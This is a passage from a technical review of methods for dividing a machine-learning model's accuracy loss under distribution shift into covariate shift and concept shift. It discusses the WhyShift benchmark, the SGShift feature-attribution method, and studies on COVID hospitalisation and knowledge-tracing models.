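Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report the largest application of DISDE in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They built a benchmark, WhyShift, from five datasets. Three come from the US census and cover income, changes of address and public health insurance. The other two cover road accidents and taxi rides. They compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 configurations, and trained more than 86,000 models. They then divided the best XGBoost model's loss of accuracy between the two shifts. XGBoost is a program that combines many decision trees.

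| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share from a changed relation | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
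| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift as a clear example of a change in the inputs. The R² column shows how well a model's accuracy on the old data predicted its accuracy on the new data. The prediction was much better in the two settings where the change in the inputs caused most of the loss. When the relation between inputs and labels had changed, the model that did best on the old data was often not the best on the new data.

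In 87.2% of the pairs of old and new data with an accuracy loss of more than 8 points, a changed relation between inputs and target caused over half of the loss. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 80%.) Liu and colleagues say there are 169 such pairs, but this seems to be the total number of natural pairs in their settings, whatever the loss. Adding up the possible targets gives 169, and at least one of these pairs, New York in 2010 and 2017, lost only 6.4 points. The percentages therefore probably refer to a smaller number of pairs, which the paper doesn't state.

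A more serious limitation for someone monitoring a model over time is that 166 of the 169 pairs compare different places. Only three compare different years, and Liu and colleagues found that changes in the inputs were prominent only in the comparisons over time. The study is good evidence that a model of tabular data may fail in another state or country because the relation between inputs and outcome is different there, but much weaker evidence about what usually goes wrong when a model stays where it is.

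The choice of data also affects the result. Liu and colleagues chose the target in each setting to cover a wide range of changes in the relation between input and label. In five older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, they found that a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on that smallest group. They expect changed relations to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label. The result for ordinary training on satellite images fits this expectation, but it is only one case.

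### Missing variables and additional labels

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most changes in the relation between inputs and outcome in tabular data. To investigate the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, they trained one model on each place, weighted both towards the inputs the two places share, and used a decision tree to find where the predictions differed most. The differences were largest among college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. These jobs often depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so the researchers added a census variable for English proficiency. The loss then fell from about 10 points to about 2.

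The same variable made no significant difference between California and South Dakota, so a variable that accounts for a changed relation in one place may be irrelevant in another. Adding 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the training data helped more when all 250 came from the group that the decision tree had identified than when they came from the whole population.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give a theoretical explanation for such results. If a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, a change in its distribution can produce covariate shift, label shift and concept shift at once. Recording other variables that carry information about the hidden one can reduce the concept shift but increase the covariate shift. In their experiments on public datasets, XGBoost models averaged 69.9% accuracy on shifted data when they used only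 variables thought to cause the label, and 77.0% when they used every available variable.

However, adding variables doesn't always reduce concept shift. In an earlier example, the clinic's readings alone showed no change, but recording age as well revealed one. Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure concept shift directly, but most of their estimates exceed the maximum possible for a label with two values, so the accuracy results are better evidence for their argument.

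### Later uses of the decomposition

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested TabPFN v2 and XGBoost on six of the WhyShift settings. Both models were more accurate in the settings dominated by covariate shift than in those dominated by concept shift. This agrees with Liu and colleagues but isn't independent confirmation, because the data are the same. The two groups of settings also involve different prediction tasks, some of which may be harder than others even without a shift.

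For three other datasets, the same study uses a measure of concept shift that can't detect a concept shift when the distribution of inputs stays the same. It compares the activations that the old and new inputs produce in a network trained on the old data, and those activations depend only on the inputs. A published figure for "concept shift" may therefore be another measurement of the inputs.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies DISDE to panels of consumers simulated by language models, using average responses instead of losses. The method can thus compare any two groups of labelled cases, not only earlier and later ones.

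An average over a whole population can hide changes that cancel out. In the earlier example, illness after a high reading became more common among the young and rarer among the old. DISDE would report no loss from the changed relation, even though the rule's error rate for young patients with high readings had doubled. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether either kind of shift has harmed any sufficiently large subgroup, then looks for the variables responsible. In simulations where only a subgroup had changed, its tests detected the change more often than two general-purpose alternatives did.

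The sizes of the two shifts may also be related. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) studies how to apply effects estimated in one population to another, and finds that the measured covariate shift can help to predict or bound the unobserved change in the relation between inputs and labels. This could be useful before the new labels arrive. But if the inputs haven't changed at all, the bound would be zero, and the clinic would wrongly rule out a new definition of illness.

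### Attributing concept shift to particular features

DISDE estimates how much harm a changed relation has done, but not which inputs have a new relation to the label. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose a method for this called SGShift, which they first released in 2025. It keeps the old model fixed and uses new labelled cases to learn a correction. For a label with two values, the corrected prediction is

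new log-odds = old model's log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₚxₚ

where x₁ to xₚ are the features. SGShift chooses the δs that minimise the loss on the new cases plus a penalty of λ(|δ₁| + … + |δₚ|). The penalty sets most of the δs to exactly zero, and the remaining features are the ones that SGShift reports as shifted.

When the clinic widens its definition, the odds of illness for a high reading rise from 1:2 to 2:1, so the correction for a high reading is ln 4, or 1.39, before the penalty shrinks it slightly. If the clinic also records age and the change is the same at every age, the correction for age is zero. The epidemic multiplies the odds by six for both readings, so a single constant, ln 6, describes the change and no feature needs its own correction.

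A more direct approach is to train separate models on the old and new data and compare them, as Liu and colleagues did. But the difference between the models combines the errors of both. SGShift learns only the change, which takes fewer new labels if the change is simple. One variant, SGShift-A, also allows for errors that the old model makes in both periods. Another, SGShift-K, adds a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. It reports a feature only if the real version explains clearly more of the change than the copy.

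Lyu and colleagues tested these methods on three medical datasets after changing the relation between the labels and randomly chosen features. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a changed feature above an unchanged one.

| Simulated change | SGShift-K | Best of three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A few features | 0.86–0.99 | 0.76–0.83 |
| More than 60% of features | 0.82–0.95 | 0.60–0.86 |

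On one dataset, SGShift-K found over half of the changed features with only 100 new cases, and over 85% with 500. These results are encouraging, but the simulations favour the method because the researchers created each change by adding a function of the chosen features to the old prediction, which is close to the form SGShift assumes.

On the unaltered datasets, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance with corrections that used fewer than a third of the features, and sometimes only one feature. Reweighting the old data to match the new inputs recovered at most 15%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift alone can't explain the losses.

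That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because reweighting can fail, as it would after the clinic's extra referrals, even when changed inputs caused the entire loss. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that their samples were too small for reweighting to work well. In a larger test on census data, an income model did worse in another state in 87 cases, and SGShift found successful corrections in all of them. Lyu and colleagues call these cases concept shift, but a fall in accuracy can have other causes.

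### Changed rules and changed circumstances

The clinic's wider definition has a close parallel in food stamps, a US programme that helps people with low incomes buy food. Reddy and colleagues note that each state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with the same income and size may have different labels if they live in different states. The inputs vary too, since Reddy and colleagues found that household attributes differ across the places in their data.

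An operator doesn't need a detector to find such a difference, because the rules are public. The operator can also build the rules into the inputs. If the main difference is a state's income limit, replacing a household's income with its income relative to that limit could remove much of the concept shift. Public health insurance in the WhyShift benchmark may be similar, since eligibility also varies between states. DISDE attributed 62% of the loss between Nebraska and Louisiana to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Different rules could explain part of that, but the decomposition can't identify the cause.

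The relation can also change while the definition stays the same, as happened when the virus that causes COVID-19 changed. Lyu and colleagues used patient records from before and after the arrival of the Omicron variant to study models that predict hospitalisation. SGShift-K ranked respiratory failure as the most changed feature for every model, with a negative correction, meaning that it had become a weaker sign that a patient would be hospitalised. Medical researchers had already observed that Omicron caused less severe disease of the lower airways, partly because it was less able to infect lung cells. SGShift-K identified the affected feature but couldn't have shown whether the virus or the definition of "hospitalised" had changed.

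Many studies report a loss without dividing it between covariate shift and concept shift. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, tested models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. They trained each model on one school year and tested it on later ones, using data from 2019 to 2024. After four years, the fall in AUROC ranged from about 0.03 for a simple model with a few parameters per skill to about 0.17 for a neural network with 12 million parameters.

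The researchers describe this as vulnerability to concept drift, but their design can't separate a change in how students learn from a change in which students use the platform. The number of students fell from 228,207 in the first year to 50,896 in the last, and the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% to 66.0%, so both kinds of shift are plausible. Because the study has labels for all five years, DISDE could divide the rise in log loss, the study's other main measure, between the two shifts if the recorded inputs overlap enough across years. It couldn't divide the fall in AUROC directly, because it requires a loss averaged over individual cases and AUROC compares pairs of cases.
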